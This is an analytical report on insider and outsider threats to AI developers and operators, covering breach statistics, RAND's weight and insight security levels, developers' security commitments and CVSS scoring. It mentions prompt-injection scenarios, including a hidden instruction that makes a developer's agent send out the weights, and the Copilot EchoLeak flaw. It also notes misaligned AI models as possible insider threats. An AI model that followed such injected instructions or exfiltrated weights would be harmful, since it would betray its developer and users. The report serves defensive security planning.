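The insider share fell from 18% to 12% in a year, but this is poor evidence that employees have become more trustworthy. Verizon now collects more bulk data on ransomware and espionage campaigns, which adds mainly breaches by outsiders. If a collection of 10,000 breaches included 1,800 by insiders, adding 5,000 by outsiders would cut the insider share from 18% to 12% even if insiders did nothing differently.

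Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) breaks the figures down by industry. The three middle columns of the table show how attackers first got in, and the overall figures in those columns leave out mistakes and misuse.

| Industry | Insider responsible | Software flaw | Phishing | Stolen or guessed credentials | Third party involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 31% | 16% | 13% | 48% |
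| Finance and insurance | 12% | 22% | 20% | 15% | 34% |
| Healthcare | 19% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 32% |
| Education | 22% | 34% | 22% | 8% | 40% |
| Manufacturing | 5% | 38% | 13% | 11% | 61% |

The insurer's own sector is close to the average for insider breaches, which Verizon says are mainly accidents in that sector. Verizon also warns that reporting rules differ between industries. Hospitals may have to report more of their mistakes than factories do, so hospital staff may not be nearly four times as risky as factory staff.

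Many of the outsiders used an insider's permissions at some point. Credentials were the way in for only 13% of the breaches that weren't mistakes or misuse, but attackers abused them at some stage in 39%. The share of breaches involving third parties rose from 15% to 30% in the previous edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), and has now reached 48%. Verizon counts a flaw in a product that the victim bought as third-party involvement, so the figure doesn't mean that suppliers' staff or systems were to blame in nearly half of all breaches.

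Physical attacks barely feature in Verizon's report. It has a category for actions that involve proximity, possession or force, but none of the six patterns with their own chapter is mainly physical. In wholesale trade, three mostly remote patterns make up 99% of breaches.

### What the records leave out

Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to someone unauthorised. Marta's €280 payment wouldn't qualify, because the insurer would lose money but no data. The records also group assets into broad classes (servers, people, user devices, network equipment and storage media), and AI models aren't one of them. If an intruder copied a model's weights, the record might show only that someone had broken into a server. Much of what the 2026 edition reports about AI concerns attackers who use it to write malware or phishing emails, rather than attacks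 on AI systems.

Counting victims also raises remote attackers' share of breaches. One ransomware gang used a flaw in Oracle's business software to compromise more than 100 organisations, and each can count as a separate breach. A malicious employee normally attacks only one organisation, their employer. If Verizon counted campaigns instead of victims, the insider share would probably be higher.

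### Attacks on AI systems in particular

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers the right systems, but its case studies include researchers' demonstrations as well as real incidents. The number of cases for each kind of access therefore partly reflects what researchers find interesting and can test, not just how often attackers use it.

MITRE's maturity labels also may not show how often attackers use a technique. MITRE uses "feasible" for techniques that work in research, "demonstrated" for those that work against realistic systems, and "realized" for those that attackers have used. In the July 2026 release, collecting publicly available models and data is labeled "realized," looking up published work on a model's weaknesses is labeled "demonstrated," and reading a company's technical blog is labeled only "feasible." Attackers presumably do read their targets' blogs, so the low label more likely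 reflects a lack of documented cases than rare use.

Remote attacks are probably overrepresented in published records. A researcher can test a public chatbot from home and publish the result. Finding out whether an engineer would sell the weights requires the employer's cooperation, and the employer has little reason to publish what it learns. However, remote attackers can hide part of their work by preparing attacks offline on a stand-in for the target model.

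The known attacks on AI companies are too varied to rank. They include distillation through fraudulent accounts, tampering with a software library, Ding's uploads from inside Google and, if prosecutors are right, a recorder behind a television at OpenAI. Distillation is the largest by volume, but its rank depends on what is counted. Alibaba's alleged activity could count as one campaign, thousands of accounts or 151 million exchanges, while Ding's theft is a single case by almost any measure.

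There is even less data on stolen weights. In their 2024 study, RAND and Irregular knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked irretrievably. One or two cases are too few to show whether insiders or outsiders are more likely to steal weights.

### What experts think is feasible

For that reason, RAND and Irregular estimated which grades of attacker could carry out each of their 38 attack vectors. They judged about a dozen feasible for states but probably not for anyone else. That leaves roughly 26 that a criminal group or an insider might manage. In most cases, a weakness to just one vector can compromise an organisation's security.

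The study supports these judgements with hundreds of real examples, which show that the methods work but not how often attackers choose them. Opinions also varied considerably on what states can do. Some of the people consulted may know more than they can publish. For example, RAND thanks Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA. He may have learned of operations that will never appear in Verizon's data, but readers can't check how such knowledge affected the estimates.

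Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts and reviewed the literature to study the theft of techniques and know-how. The experts rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. They gave the same rating to other risks outside computing, especially weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures. An OC1 attacker has only a few days and $1,000, but that may be enough to buy a conference ticket and talk to an indiscreet engineer.

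A feasible attack may still be rare, either because few people want what it would obtain or because they have an easier way to get it. Oskar could easily break a window at the insurer's branch office, but he probably never will. Feasibility ratings therefore can't replace counts of actual attacks, even when the experts are right about every vector.

### Can insiders be rarer and still more worrying?

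The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they first seem to, because the same event can support both the claim that most attackers are outsiders and the claim that employees are the weak point. Human intelligence often involves an outsider persuading or deceiving an insider. If a fraudster persuades an employee to reveal a password, Verizon records an external attacker who used deception. In Verizon's data, people unintentionally played some part in 62% of breaches and outsiders caused 88%, so many breaches must involve both. About a quarter of the espionage incidents involved deceiving someone. Some spies posed as recruiters to get information from a target's employees, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues could reasonably call human intelligence.

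Frequency also differs from severity. If an attack succeeds *f* times a year on average and costs *L* each time, the expected annual loss is

**f × L**

In an invented example, people like Marta obtain €280 from the insurer 50 times a year, an expected yearly loss of €14,000. There is also a 2% chance each year that an engineer sells the customer database, which would cost the insurer €5 million, so the expected yearly loss is €100,000. The remote attack is 2,500 times as frequent, but its expected yearly loss is about a seventh as large.

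The €5 million is not unusually high. According to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, IBM studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 and found an average cost of $6 million, or $11.5 million for American companies. Because every organisation in the study had been breached, these averages can help estimate *L* but not *f*. They also combine many kinds of breach, so they don't show whether insider breaches cost more. Verizon says only that the damage from a malicious employee can occasionally match or exceed that from an external attack.

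An individual insider is also riskier than the totals suggest, because there are far fewer insiders than outsiders. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 employees and a million outsiders might plausibly attack it. If deliberate misuse accounts for 3.4% of breaches and outsiders for 88%, the risk per person is

**(0.034 / 1,000) ÷ (0.88 / 1,000,000) ≈ 39**

times as high for an employee. The million is a guess, and a larger crowd of outsiders would make the ratio larger. The calculation is no reason to distrust a particular employee, since the chance that any one of them causes a breach is still very small.

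The assets differ as well. Verizon's cases in finance and insurance mostly exposed internal documents and personal data. The two RAND studies concern weights and research, which few companies have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Over a year, that is a factor of

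**2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8**

A rival that had missed a year's progress and stole all of it could, in principle, reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power. This is an upper limit on the gain from one theft, because developers publish many improvements and no single company holds all the rest. But the possible saving in computing power helps explain why a state might spend years recruiting someone at an AI developer and take no interest in an insurer.

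What a victim owns affects who attacks it. Espionage was a motive in 71% of the breaches Verizon recorded at utilities, compared with 3% in finance and insurance. An AI developer with a leading model may attract more spies than an average technology company, and breach data for the whole industry would not show the difference.

### Could hidden insiders overturn the count?

A case enters Verizon's data only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, and a contributor has access to a sufficiently detailed record of it. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves by demanding money, but an insider who copies files with ordinary permissions may go unnoticed for a long time, as Ding did at Google for more than eighteen months. A delay that long could keep a case out of the edition covering the year it happened.

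Verizon acknowledges part of this problem, saying that ransomware may be overrepresented in its data and that it is less likely to learn of classified breaches. Its stated margin of error, at most 0.9 percentage points for the full set of breaches, covers only random sampling variation, not cases that had no chance of being included.

The size of the bias that would change the picture is easy to calculate. Let *I* and *O* be the true numbers of insider and outsider breaches, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a breach of each kind enters the data. The recorded ratio is then

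**(a × I) / (b × O)**

The recorded ratio of insider breaches to other breaches is 12 to 88. If insiders actually caused half of all breaches, *I* would equal *O*, so *b* would have to be 88/12, or about 7.3, times as large as *a*. If deliberate misuse accounted for half, every other kind of breach would have to be about 28.5 times as likely to be recorded as deliberate misuse. The table shows what smaller differences would imply.

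| How many times likelier other breaches are to enter the data | True share, all insider breaches | True share, deliberate misuse only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 12% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 21% | 7% |
| 5 | 41% | 15% |
| 10 | 58% | 26% |

Even with a tenfold bias, deliberate insiders would be responsible for only about a quarter of breaches, so the bias would have to be much larger for them to cause most breaches. They could quite plausibly cause two or three times their recorded share.

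Employers appear to miss some insiders. North Korean IT workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, where some became top performers. Verizon estimates that they used about 15,000 identities, typically three to five each, which implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers. It stresses that this estimate is uncertain, partly because companies don't have to disclose that they hired one. The estimate is several times the 766 recorded cases of misuse, but the two aren't directly comparable, because most of these workers seem to have wanted wages, and taking only a salary isn't a data breach. Other researchers have found them applying for jobs in AI, where the same access could be worth much more to their government.

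Careless leaks are also far more common than breach totals indicate. Verizon analysed 858,440 alerts from software that detects employees sending company data to outside AI tools. Source code was the most common type of data. Research or technical documents were involved in 3.2% of the alerts, or about 27,000 if the percentage applies to the whole set. These alerts are violations of company policy that may not have harmed anyone, but most would never appear in a count of confirmed breaches.

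Many breaches by outsiders also go unreported, and victims don't know about others. A state that breaks in remotely to spy has as much reason to stay quiet as a state that recruits an employee. Verizon's data could even overrepresent state operations that researchers have exposed, because Verizon collects data in bulk from publicly known espionage campaigns. It is therefore clearer which way the data is probably biased for insiders than for states.

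The size of either bias can't be measured from public data, which include only the cases somebody found. A company could learn something about the bias in its own data by having trusted employees stage thefts and counting how many its security team noticed. The result would apply only to that company's monitoring and to the kinds of theft the testers had thought of.

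## How do security levels treat insiders and outsiders?

A developer has to decide how much to spend on stopping insider attacks without knowing how common they are. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, let it base that decision on how capable an attacker it wants to stop. Each level should stop attackers of the operational capacity with the same number. RAND interviewed 32 experts and drew up a list of measures for each level. Each list includes all the measures for the levels below it. RAND offers the lists as a reference for security teams, not as a standard to certify against. They cover only the theft of weights, so they apply to the developer of the insurer's model and not to the insurer.

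### SL1 to SL3: from passwords to restricted interfaces

SL1 consists of ordinary good security practice. Staff sign in with a second factor and install updates within two weeks, and the developer encrypts the weights and logs access to them. RAND thinks this reliably stops only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2, the developer keeps the weights on servers, not laptops. Anyone who works with them needs a hardware security key, and the system records each interaction in a log that nobody can edit. The whole development team may still have access. RAND excludes insiders from the threat model at this level, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for such a system. An SL2 developer could defeat Marta's fake login page and still lose the weights to one of its own engineers.

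SL2 doesn't cover insiders because RAND puts them in OC3, alongside criminal syndicates. RAND generally advises organisations to get one level working well before paying for the next, so a developer that follows this advice addresses insiders, one of its biggest risks, only after SL1 and SL2 are working well.

SL3 brings insiders in, mainly by restricting how people use the weights. Even authorised staff can reach them only through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three kinds:

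- Functions that the security team has checked, which accept an input and return a result. The checking is harder than it sounds. A function that returns one weight looks harmless, but an engineer could run it once for every weight and collect the whole model.
- A server on which researchers can run any code they like, with a cap on how much data can leave.
- A room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

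RAND would limit access to the capped server to 100 people, access to the isolated room to 50, and the ability to copy the weights to 20. It acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and studying how models work, break these rules because they require full access.

The developer also starts an insider-threat programme that checks every employee's background, screens those with access to sensitive systems every six months, and teaches staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. In most cases there was apparently no such warning, which is a good reason to restrict the interfaces as well. These restrictions also work against an outsider who has stolen an employee's password.

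### How long would the weights take to leave?

An output limit exploits the size of the weights. If the file has size *S* and data can leave at a rate *r*, the time needed to take it is

**t = S / r**

At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could steal one terabyte in about 28 hours, which fits within a weekend. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take about 116 days.

RAND points out that models still work reasonably well with only four bits per weight, so a thief may not need the whole file. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a four-bit copy is a quarter of the size. The last three limits in the table are examples from RAND.

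| Limit on output | Full model, 1 terabyte | Four-bit copy, 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 29 days |
| 50 researchers with 1 gigabyte a month each | 20 months | 5 months |
| 5% of the full model a year | 20 years | 5 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 71 years |

RAND gives the last rate as about 100 bits a second, but the correct figure is about 111 bytes a second, nearly nine times as high.

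The researchers' quotas also conflict with another of RAND's suggestions, that total output should stay below 1% of the weights a year. Fifty people using their full quotas could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of this model. The quotas are a strong defence against a lone dishonest researcher, who would need 83 years to take the full file, but a much weaker one against an outsider who has taken over all 50 accounts.

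RAND advises developers to set their limits on the assumption that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its file size. Many models, for example, consist partly of separate "experts", so a thief who stole a quarter of the weights might gain dangerous capabilities.

A rate limit only slows a theft, and someone still has to notice it. Google took more than eighteen months to notice Linwei Ding's first upload. If it took that long to notice a theft limited to 100 kilobytes a second, the full terabyte would already have been gone for over a year. The limit protects small files even less. If the insurer's customer database were 5 gigabytes, a thief could copy it out in about 14 hours at that rate.

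RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. That harm seems to depend largely on what the machine is for. A limit of five per cent of a terabyte a year allows about 1,600 bytes a second. A token of English text takes roughly four bytes, so the machine could send 400 tokens a second, which is enough for eight customers who each receive 50 but too little for a popular chatbot.

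The developer could apply the limit to each protected server separately, since RAND allows a protected setup to be a single device. But then someone drawing data from 1,000 servers at once could collect the whole terabyte in about a week. Output limits therefore look much more practical for research machines, which only need to return charts and test results, than for a public service.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others said such a large cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks restricted interfaces can ease this conflict considerably.

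### SL4 and SL5: when the attacker is a state

SL4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies. At this level, RAND no longer relies on software alone for the most important controls. Hardware, such as a cable with limited bandwidth, enforces the output limit on every connection, so an administrator can't disable the limit through software. RAND also requires confidential computing that withstands physical attacks. It noted in 2024 that the versions for graphics processors didn't meet this requirement, and the cheap interposers of 2025 show that the main processors have a similar gap.

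Several SL4 measures assume that an attacker controls more than one employee or account. Guards and digital locks prevent even two people acting together from reaching the machines without further approval. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so an attacker who has taken over several accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight. For staff with direct access, RAND recommends a programme comparable to the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND also recommends that the developer vet its investors, who could press management to weaken security.

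At SL5 the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, or inside special hardware that can run and fine-tune a model but can't output the weights. RAND knew of no such hardware in 2024. Nobody works with the system alone, and people with access to sensitive material get bodyguards, because an attacker might threaten them. Several people must approve each transfer out of the isolated network, and at most 50 gigabytes may leave each month. That limit still allows a terabyte to leave in 20 months, so these approvals matter at least as much as the cap.

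RAND also increases the number of independent security layers, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 1% at SL3 and 0.01% at SL4. But an insider who administers two of the four SL4 layers may get through both at once, leaving only two layers and raising the chance to 1%.

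In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top two levels. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3's measures would be enough against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Has anyone got closer to SL5?

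The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the task force's preliminary draft, which concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips.

The draft puts model development on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building and running only approved, digitally signed code. A physical limit on bandwidth at the edge of each enclave should prevent theft even if every other defense fails. The limit would also make it hard to train one model across several sites, because any transfer above it would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest one delivery a day to synchronize the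 sites, but call the idea speculative and ask for better ones.

The plan for insiders sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only the top tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, and only in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but leave open whether private vetting can be good enough. They also count misaligned AI models as a distinct kind of insider threat, though the draft has no measures specifically for such models yet.

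RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for SL5 buildings that run finished models. The design uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who helped write RAND's original study, calls for a national programme to reach that level. SL5 remains a goal, and Thiergart and colleagues say that commercial AI chips still fall short of it, partly because chipmakers exclude physical attacks.

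RAND wrote its security levels to address theft, so even a developer that reached SL5 might not be safe from sabotage. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST write a parallel set of voluntary standards against tampering. These would have three levels, and the upper two would match SL4 and SL5.

### When the secret fits in a conversation

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or read them out over the telephone. People can do both with an idea, such as a training technique. A one-page description has about 3,000 characters, so it could be sent out in 27 seconds even under RAND's strictest example of an output limit, 400 kilobytes an hour. An employee could also explain the technique in person.

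Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote a separate set of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five grades of attacker used for the weight security levels. A developer first meets a suitable level for its weights and then adds the measures for insights. The two levels need not match, so a company that thought its weights were the more likely target could protect them at SL4 and its research at ISL2.

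The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that each person knows only the part they need. ISL1 has no compartments, and the higher levels add them gradually, along with other measures for staff.

| Level | Compartments | Examples of other measures for staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it | Exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers |
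| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names and access lists | Software that looks for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart | Travel rules, compulsory holidays, false information planted to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to two of the top compartments | No remote work on insights, living quarters on site |

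The compulsory holidays are included because a stand-in may notice something the usual person has been hiding. The insight levels also introduce measures against insiders at ISL2, one level earlier than the weight levels.

An output limit slows a thief down, whereas a compartment limits what any one person can reveal. Suppose a training recipe depends on five techniques, and five teams each know one of them. A rival would have to recruit someone from every team to get the whole recipe. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of succeeding with all five would be

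**0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%**

Without compartments, recruiting one person would be enough.

This works only if the teams can work separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that the ISL5 rule is particularly burdensome for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. They also warn that an internal AI tool, such as a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase, may reveal one team's secrets to another without any employee breaking a rule.

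The 20 experts in this study agreed that compartments are essential but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. The disagreement was over whether a company's ideas are valuable enough to justify the disruption, since nobody seriously disputed that the higher levels are expensive.

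### Which insiders do developers promise to stop?

A developer's security standard may not cover every attacker. Anthropic ties its AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, which are sets of technical and operational measures, to what its models can do. In May 2025 it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

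This revision considerably changes the logic of the insider exclusion, though Anthropic called it minor. Previously, the promise excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and under a state's control. It now excludes insiders who meet either condition.

| Insider | Explicitly excluded before May 2025? | Excluded from May 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated engineer who wants money | No | No |
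| Highly sophisticated engineer who wants money | No | Yes |
| Unsophisticated engineer whom a state is blackmailing | No | Yes |
| Highly sophisticated engineer who works for a state | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company justified the February 2026 version as a response to a collective action problem: if it slowed down to build safeguards and its competitors didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead. The main chapters of the version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Notes on the ASLs are now in an appendix. The 2025 footnote is therefore good evidence only of what Anthropic promised at the time.

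OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases safeguards on a model's capability. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. These rules determine when OpenAI needs safeguards, but not which attackers the safeguards should stop.

A critical blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the security controls for High models as mostly principles, such as "Zero Trust", which means checking every request, even those from inside the network. This is sound advice, but it doesn't tell readers whether OpenAI expects to stop a researcher who is secretly working for a foreign government. The post adds that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its response to Critical capabilities.

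OpenAI (2026) has added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its practices, including some that go beyond the law. OpenAI introduced emergency safeguards after the Hugging Face incident. Abdullahi writes in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that the bigger test will be whether the next version makes them permanent.

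### Is it reasonable to leave some insiders out?

Cost is one argument for doing so. At SL4, RAND recommends a security team of about 100 people, counterintelligence support where possible, and a willingness to prioritize preventing leaks over other goals. A smaller developer might have to stop competing to pay for all that. A private company also has limited ability to find out whether a foreign government is threatening an employee's parents.

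The better argument for Anthropic's footnote is that it was candid. If a developer can't stop a trained spy on its own staff, promising to do so would mislead the regulators and customers who relied on that promise. Anthropic at least disclosed what its promise didn't cover, so they could plan for the rest.

Attackers can choose a route that the developer hasn't defended. For example, a state whose hackers are kept out could recruit insiders instead. RAND's experts estimated a 60–80% chance that a standard state operation could successfully use bribery, and the same for extortion. For top-priority operations, both figures were above 80%. These estimates assume a target with only SL1 security, so a well-defended developer should do better. But RAND also warns that spending on defences against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in defences against another. The Foundation for American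 Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes sophisticated insiders in its threat model for the data centres that train leading models.

"Sophisticated" is also hard to define. After a theft, a company could always say that the thief was sophisticated, and nobody could show that it had broken its promise.

A developer can exclude a group of attackers from its security promise and still apply its controls to them. For example, a hardware limit on output slows thieves equally, whatever their skill. For the insiders it can't promise to stop, a developer could publish the largest share of the model's weights that one employee could take in a year and how quickly it expects to notice the theft. Outside testers with an employee's credentials could then check both figures.

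## What should an operator defend first?

The insurer can't pay for every defence at once, so it has to rank them. Security teams often start from the severity scores that software companies and public databases publish for each new flaw. The most widely used system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The rating depends heavily on the access an attacker needs.

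### How access enters a severity score

In CVSS version 3.1, an analyst judges how far a successful attack would damage confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*), meaning whether data stays secret, stays correct and stays within reach. Each gets a value of 0.56 for total loss, 0.22 for some loss or 0 for none. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the impact of a flaw that harms only the component containing it as

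**impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]**

If an attack causes total loss of all three, this comes to 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87. A second formula measures how easy the flaw is to exploit:

**exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U**

*V* depends on the attacker's route, *K* on the complexity of the attack, *P* on the privileges the attacker must already have, and *U* on whether another person has to act. The analyst adds the two results, caps the sum at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth.

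*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the numerical values. The flaws below all cause total loss, are simple to exploit (*K* = 0.77) and need no help from a user (*U* = 0.85).

| Access needed | V | P | Exploitability | Sum with impact | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no privileges | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.89 | 9.76 | 9.8 | Critical |
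| Network, administrator privileges | 0.85 | 0.27 | 1.23 | 7.11 | 7.2 | High |
| Physical contact, no privileges | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 6.79 | 6.8 | Medium |

The damage is the same in each row, so the three-point range comes entirely from differences in access. A team that starts with the "critical" flaws and works down the list would fix the physical flaw last.

The method also reproduces both of the scores given to EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. Both treat it as a network attack that needs no privileges and no action by a user. The US National Vulnerability Database counted only a total loss of confidentiality, which gives 6.42 × 0.56 + 3.89 = 7.48, or 7.5 after rounding. Microsoft's score includes some loss of integrity and uses a different formula, for attacks that cross a security boundary. If *B* is the part of the first formula in square brackets, here about 0.657, the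 score is

**1.08 × [7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)¹⁵ + exploitability] ≈ 9.29**

which rounds up to 9.3. An assistant that can read a whole company's mail and files has no obvious boundary, so analysts will probably keep disagreeing about flaws like this one.

Nobody has published a reason for the fifteenth power. Mell and colleagues explain that the experts who maintain CVSS sorted a set of real flaws by severity, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that fitted. To check the fit, Mell and colleagues had 12 of these experts compare 66 kinds of flaw, which cover 90% of those in the US database. CVSS scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most, from those of the closest scoring system consistent with the experts' combined judgements. This is good evidence that the equation reproduces its maintainers' opinions. The study didn't compare scores with actual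 attacks or losses, so it doesn't show that fixing flaws in order of score saves the most money.

### What changed in version 4.0

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit that maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), released version 4.0 in November 2023. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets and had experts compare the sets to rank them. This method replaced the single equation that analysts used before.

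Access still matters. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*, from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains how one part of the sorting combines route, privileges and user interaction into three levels. A flaw reaches the top level only if an attacker can exploit it over a network, with no privileges and no help from a user. Any flaw that requires physical contact goes to the bottom level. The three flaws in the table therefore fall into the top, middle and bottom levels, in the same order as before.

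FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) describes attacks in more detail than version 3.1 did. Analysts now record separately whether an attack depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control, such as winning a race between two processes. They also rate damage to other systems separately from damage to the flawed one, and can include harm to people. These changes make the system better suited to robots and cars.

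FIRST wants operators to adjust the published base score for their own circumstances. The base score assumes that attackers are already exploiting the flaw and that the affected machine is highly important. An operator can lower it if nobody has exploited the flaw or published a way to do so, or if the machine matters less. The label CVSS-B marks a score without these adjustments, and CVSS-BTE marks one with both. Public databases usually supply only CVSS-B, because their maintainers can't know what the insurer keeps on its branch server.

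### Why the scores favour remote flaws

FIRST gives network flaws higher scores on the assumption that more people can reach them. This makes sense for a product with thousands of customers, but it is less helpful to an insurer that keeps its servers in an unlocked cupboard on a corridor shared with a body shop. The number of possible attackers also affects how likely an attack is, so a score that seems to measure only severity already includes a rough guess at how often people will attack.

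CVSS is harder to apply to insiders, because it rates flaws and Daniel doesn't need one. When he adds a sentence to the system prompt, the software works as designed, so there is nothing to score. A flaw gets a lower score if only an administrator can exploit it, even though Daniel is an administrator. FIRST's scoring also doesn't consider how an attacker got the necessary privileges. If Marta has tricked Daniel into giving her his password, she can exploit the flaw scored 7.2 as easily as the one scored 9.8.

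Oskar's sticker is also hard to classify. FIRST defines a physical attack as one in which the attacker touches or manipulates the vulnerable system, but Oskar touches only the car. Since the photograph arrives through the upload form, an analyst might reasonably call the attack a network attack.

CVSS scores are still useful for deciding which of two hundred software updates to install this week, but not for deciding whether the insurer should spend its next $15,000 on updates, login security or a lock. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, puts monetary losses outside the standard's scope.

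### An estimate in money

The insurer can compare different kinds of attack by multiplying the chance of each by its cost. The figures below are invented, and are in dollars so that they can be compared with a developer's. The insider loss is smaller than in the earlier example because it covers minor thefts as well as the sale of a whole database.

| Route | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
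|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Injected data | 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Insider | 2% | $2 million | $40,000 |
| Queries | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Physical access | 0.1% | $2 million | $2,000 |

The total is $198,000 a year. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is

**1 − (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.999) ≈ 41%**

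Without queries, it falls to about 16%. The insurer will therefore mostly see the kind of attack that takes the fewest resources, and managers who react to what they have seen may spend too much defending against it.

The most expensive route isn't automatically the best place to spend the next dollar. If a control costs *c* a year and prevents a share *r* of attacks that have a yearly chance *p* and a loss *L*, its net value is

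**r × p × L − c**

Suppose hardware security keys for the staff cost $15,000 a year and prevent 80% of credential thefts. Their net benefit is 0.8 × $100,000 − $15,000 = $65,000 a year. A better lock on the server cupboard might cost $100 a year and prevent 90% of physical attacks, for a net benefit of $1,700. The lock's net benefit is much smaller, but it saves $18 for every dollar spent, while the keys save only about $5. The insurer should buy both, without waiting for physical attacks to reach the top of its list of threats.

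### The same estimate for a developer

For a developer whose weights are worth $1 billion, the invented chance of credential theft is lower than the insurer's, because few accounts can reach the weights and staff already use hardware keys. The chance of a physical attack is higher, because a foreign government might think the weights worth a break-in. The injected-data attack is a hidden instruction that makes one of the developer's own agents send the weights out. The attack through queries is distillation, which is nearly certain to happen but copies only some of the model's abilities.

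| Route | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 2% | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Stolen credentials | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Physical access | 0.3% | $1 billion | $3 million |
| Queries | 90% | $3 million | $2.7 million |
| Injected data | 0.2% | $1 billion | $2 million |

Insiders move from third place to first, and physical attacks move from last to third. The change depends partly on the assumption about logins. If credential theft had the same 5% chance as at the insurer, it would still rank first, at $50 million.

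The figure for queries is even less certain. Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much distillation has helped them, so the cost to the developers they copy is unknown. If that cost were $30 million a year instead of $3 million, queries would be the largest item in the table.

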